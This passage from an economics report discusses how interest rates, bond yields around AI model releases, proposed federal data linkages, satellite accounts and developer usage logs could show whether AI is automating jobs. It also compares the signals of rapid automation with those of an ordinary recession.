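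Total tax receipts might hardly move, so the split between taxes on wages and company tax is more informative than the sum. The hypothetical firm from the start of this report lost 30 agents on $60,000 each while its owners' income rose by $1.5 million. If the people it would have hired found no other work, the government would lose about $275,000 a year in Social Security and Medicare contributions, plus income tax, but could collect up to $315,000 more in company tax.

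### The interest-rate test

Real interest rates, which are returns after inflation, could react before any firm automated anything, because investors trade on what they expect. In the United States, investors can read these rates from the yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, because people save less when they don't expect to live to use the money.

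The argument rests on a standard equation for the real interest rate:

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, and δ is the yearly chance that savings become worthless, for instance because of extinction. The variable g is expected consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term accounts for uncertainty about growth, whose variance is σ². People who are unsure of the future save more, which lowers the interest rate. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) breaks interest rates into the same four parts.

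Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and both uncertainty and the risk of extinction are negligible. The real interest rate would be about 3% if growth were 2%, and about 31% if growth were 30%. Someone who will be 30% richer next year values a dollar received then at about 77 cents today, so they won't lend without a return that makes up the difference.

However, investors are rarely certain, and bond yields respond weakly to small probabilities. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth for 15 years, after which growth either jumps to 30% for another 15 years or stays at 2%.

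| Probability that growth jumps | Price today of $1,000 paid in 30 years | Real yield per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $410 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $370 | 3.4% |
| 25% | $310 | 4.0% |
| 50% | $210 | 5.3% |
| 100% | $11 | 16.3% |

A one-in-ten chance of a boom adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the bond's yield. Faster growth could hardly add more, because even if the boom would make the bond worthless, the bond would keep nine tenths of its ordinary value today. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond paid out would have almost the same effect, so yields can't show whether investors are anticipating a boom or a catastrophe.

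In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says he thinks growth above 10% would certainly show in interest rates, but that growth of 5%, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect.

Past data give the theory some support. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates preceded faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They get similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But none of those countries grew at close to 30%, and the 20-year periods overlap so much that they provide few independent cases.

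### Why rates might not rise

Uncertainty could cancel most of the effect of faster growth on interest rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' spending on AI that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the real rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point.

Bond yields could also fall during an AI boom if the people who buy bonds are not the people who get rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In his model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who fear for their wages want safe savings, which pushes bond yields down.

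Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI mostly supplied more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to them. If it supplied new products, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years, people might save eagerly to afford them, which could keep interest rates low through an enormous boom.

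Investors may also be wrong. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low interest rates of the time to mean either that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who believed markets were underestimating it could bet on rising rates, but might have to wait a decade for other investors to agree.

Despite these objections, a jump of several percentage points in long-term real interest rates, with no war or debt crisis to explain it, would be strong evidence that investors expected something drastic. The objections do more to weaken the opposite inference, so ordinary rates are much weaker evidence that nothing drastic is coming.

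### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. Real yields also fell.

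The study uses the forecasting site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Of the 30 releases, 17 coincided with forecasters moving their median date for general AI earlier, and 13 with them moving it later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, which is the opposite of what the simple growth theory predicts.

To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. Across all 30 dates, the fall was larger than chance would usually produce within 15 trading days of a release (p = 0.039, after a correction for testing many bonds), but not within 30 (p = 0.132). The result was stronger for the 17 "faster" releases, with p-values of 0.007 within 15 trading days and 0.040 within 30.

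If γ is 2, the consumption equation, taken literally, implies that each release lowered the annual growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, enough to lower an expectation of 2% growth to 0.5%. Alternatively, investors might have cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or the end of scarcity, by 2.9 points in total. Both changes are hard to believe. The study acknowledges that such estimates may seem surprisingly large and considers other explanations.

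One explanation is Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so buy more bonds. A third is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, though the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

There are also reasons to doubt that investors were reacting to AI at all. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is odd if they carried important news about AI. In the first version of the study, which covered 2023 and 2024, yields moved no more than usual around releases, though the moves were more consistently downward. The finding is worth following as more models come out, but it is not yet reliable evidence of what investors expect from AI.

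### Where yields stand in late 2026

Real yields are high by recent standards. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Four days later, Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reported a slightly higher rate. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the 30-year real yield at 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced that bond in 2010.

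AI is only one possible cause of higher yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the tariff announcements of April 2025 and again after the war with Iran began. The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes expected inflation, hit its low for the year of 4.632% on 27 February, the day before the war began. By 23 November it was 5.295%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

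Economists disagree about whether some of these forces raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, as a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly lowering the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail with the economy in balance. AI can also raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies are borrowing heavily for data centres. Halperin mentions one Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

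A real yield near 3% is roughly what the equation gives for ordinary growth. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, thinks this yield is too low even for a repeat of the 1990s, when about eight years of faster productivity growth left output per hour 14% above its earlier trend. Yields are therefore consistent with investors expecting AI to be a useful technology, with a small chance of something much bigger.

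### Eleven proposals for better data

Bond yields reflect at most what investors expect, not what firms are doing. The Economic Innovation Group's June 2026 proposals mainly concern linking records of AI use to employment records. The *Quarterly Workforce Indicators* in the table are Census Bureau figures on jobs, pay, hires and departures, which come from state unemployment insurance records.

| Proposal | What it would add | What existed in June 2026 |
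|---|---|---|
| Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, and more often in the biweekly one | AI's effect on firms' demand for workers | Occasional questions, and two biweekly supplements |
| Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Hires and departures by occupation | A trial using tax returns, and reporting rules in Washington state |
| Ask about AI in the survey of vacancies and turnover | Hires and layoffs at firms that use AI | A request from a group of senators |
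| Ask about AI in the household survey | Who uses AI, at work and at home | Researchers' own surveys |
| Link surveys of AI use to employment records | Hiring at firms with and without AI | The separate datasets |
| Share data between AI laboratories and statistical agencies | Employment at firms that buy AI | Methods for matching patents to firms |
| Identify AI start-ups in business applications | An early count of new AI firms | A prototype |
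| Link more university records to employment records | Graduates' jobs and pay by subject | A programme with patchy coverage |
| Standardise laboratories' usage data | Comparable figures on tasks | Separate publications by each laboratory |
| Add the national directory of new hires | Faster figures on hires and benefit claims | The directory |
| Support research with confidential linked data | Better evidence on cause and effect | A network of secure research centres |

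Linking firms' AI use to their employment records would do the most to settle whether AI is causing changes in employment. Of the 1.2 million firms in the Census Bureau's biweekly survey, 10% to 15% reply, or 120,000 to 180,000 firms. If a quarter of those use AI, researchers could track hiring at 30,000 to 45,000 firms before and after they adopted it. If the records also included occupations, researchers could check whether a firm that adopted AI stopped hiring young service agents but kept hiring electricians.

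Researchers would need data from before firms adopt AI as much as data from after. Revelio Labs finds that firms that advertised for staff to integrate AI have since grown their headcount 27% more than other firms, but they were already growing faster. Senior jobs at these firms grew by 31% and junior jobs by 6%.

Employers' answers may also be more useful if collected soon. Goldschlag expects managers' accounts of AI's effects to become less reliable, because the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate those effects from the effects of other changes at the firm.

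None of the eleven proposals was fully in place in June 2026, and several needed new money or legal permission to share data. The nearest thing to an adopted measure was a question on AI spending in the 2025 round of another Census survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The survey's 2024 results were still unpublished in mid-2026, so at the same pace the first answers on AI spending won't appear before mid-2027.

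Political support for measuring AI's effect on work is broader than the progress so far. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked the main statistical agencies to study the subject. Goldschlag also cites the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senator Jim Banks, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both bills would bring this research together in a federal hub, but neither was law when the proposals came out.

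### Satellite accounts

The eleven proposals don't include a satellite account for AI, which would be published alongside GDP. BEA has produced satellite accounts for subjects including outdoor recreation and the digital economy. These accounts let statisticians try new methods without changing the main series.

An account for AI could record what firms and households pay for it, how much computing goes to training and inference, and how much of the supply comes from abroad. It would also need a price index that holds the quality of the work constant. For the legal firm in the earlier example, the account could show the $2,000 AI purchase, the fall in the firm's contribution to GDP, and an estimate of how much work the AI did. Readers could then tell whether the contribution fell because documents became cheaper or because the firm produced fewer of them.

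Korinek and McKelvey's estimates are an unofficial prototype. Goldschlag also points to a blueprint by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson for including AI investment and use in US national statistics. Official versions would probably appear once a year, which is too slow for a first warning. They would be most useful for interpreting faster measurements such as electricity use, because better software can do more work with the same power. They could also include computing that developers use themselves, which sales figures leave out.

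### What developers choose to publish

AI developers hold the most direct evidence of automation. Their logs record, often within seconds, whether a customer asks for help with a task or hands over all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies that sort conversations into work tasks. In Anthropic's first study, software development and writing made up about half of all use, but in 36% of occupations, AI was used for at least a quarter of tasks.

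Each developer sees only its own customers. If a bank moved 10 million automated requests a month from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's logs would show a surge in automation and OpenAI's would show a decline, even though the bank was doing the same work as before. Adding up all developers' figures would solve this, but only if they classified tasks the same way.

Logs also cover only conversations. They can show that a model answered a million complaints for a company, but not whether the company's staff moved to other work or left, or whether it ever had staff for this work. Developers usually don't know their customers' industry codes either, and a large company may have offices in several industries. Goldschlag therefore wants the statistical agencies to match developers' customer lists to employment records under the agencies' own privacy rules.

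The most serious weakness of developers' voluntary reports is that a developer can stop publishing them. Goldschlag warns that any private firm may decide that publishing statistics is no longer worthwhile. A developer under political pressure over job losses would have a motive to drop an unfavourable series or change its definitions, and this risk is greatest when the figures matter most. The reports may also leave out a developer's use of its own unreleased models. A standing agreement with a statistical agency would be harder to abandon quietly, though a developer could still refuse to renew it.

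### Telling automation from a recession

Falling employment alone doesn't show that automation is the cause, because recessions also reduce employment. The table compares the same measurements in an ordinary recession, when customers spend less, and during rapid automation, when firms can produce as much or more with fewer people.

| Measurement | Ordinary recession | Rapid automation |
|---|---|---|
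| Long-term real interest rates | Usually fall | Uncertain, but a jump of several points would be a strong sign |
| Computing capacity and electricity | Growth slows, after a delay | Both keep rising, and the computers are busy |
| AI usage and spending | Growth slows as firms cut budgets | Both rise at the firms whose staff is shrinking |
| Hiring | Falls widely, including in construction and factories | Falls mainly in exposed occupations |
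| Payrolls | Fall | Fall in exposed occupations, and may grow elsewhere |
| Business formation | Fewer new firms plan to hire | More new firms, but a smaller share plan to hire |
| Tax receipts | Taxes on wages and profits both fall | Taxes on wages weaken while taxes on profits hold up |
| Revenue per employee | Often falls | Rises, unless prices collapse |

Imagine an industry with $100 billion of sales and 500,000 employees, or $200,000 of revenue per employee. If employers cut 25,000 jobs in a recession while sales fall by 8%, revenue per employee drops to about $194,000. If they cut the same number because of automation while sales grow by 4%, it rises to about $219,000. Payroll figures alone would not distinguish the two cases.

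Revenue can mislead, however. If competition forced automated firms to halve their prices, their revenue would fall as it does in a recession, and taxes on profits might fall too. An analyst would then need to count the work done, such as claims processed or returns filed. If firms process more claims with fewer people and more AI, weak demand does not explain the job losses. Output per hour alone cannot distinguish automation from a recession, since it also rose in the United States in 2009, when employers were cutting staff faster than production.

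A recession and automation can also happen together. Firms may use a downturn to introduce systems they had been putting off, so that jobs disappear during the recession and don't return afterwards. Spending on AI might fall at first as budgets shrink. The best evidence of automation would come in the recovery, if orders returned to their old level and hiring resumed for builders and nurses but not for claims handlers.

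Mild automation wouldn't produce a detectable pattern. In the most modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to the unemployment rate. That rise in unemployment is less than half of the smallest three-month change the household survey can reliably detect.

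The most convincing evidence of rapid automation would be the same firms showing increasing AI use, falling employment in exposed occupations and steady or rising physical output, while hiring continued in work that AI can't do. A recession could produce the fall in employment but would be very unlikely to produce the rest. Payroll companies could supply the employment figures within about six weeks, and AI developers could supply the usage figures almost at once. Measures of physical output would take longer, and matching all three firm by firm would require the kind of linked data that Goldschlag proposes.
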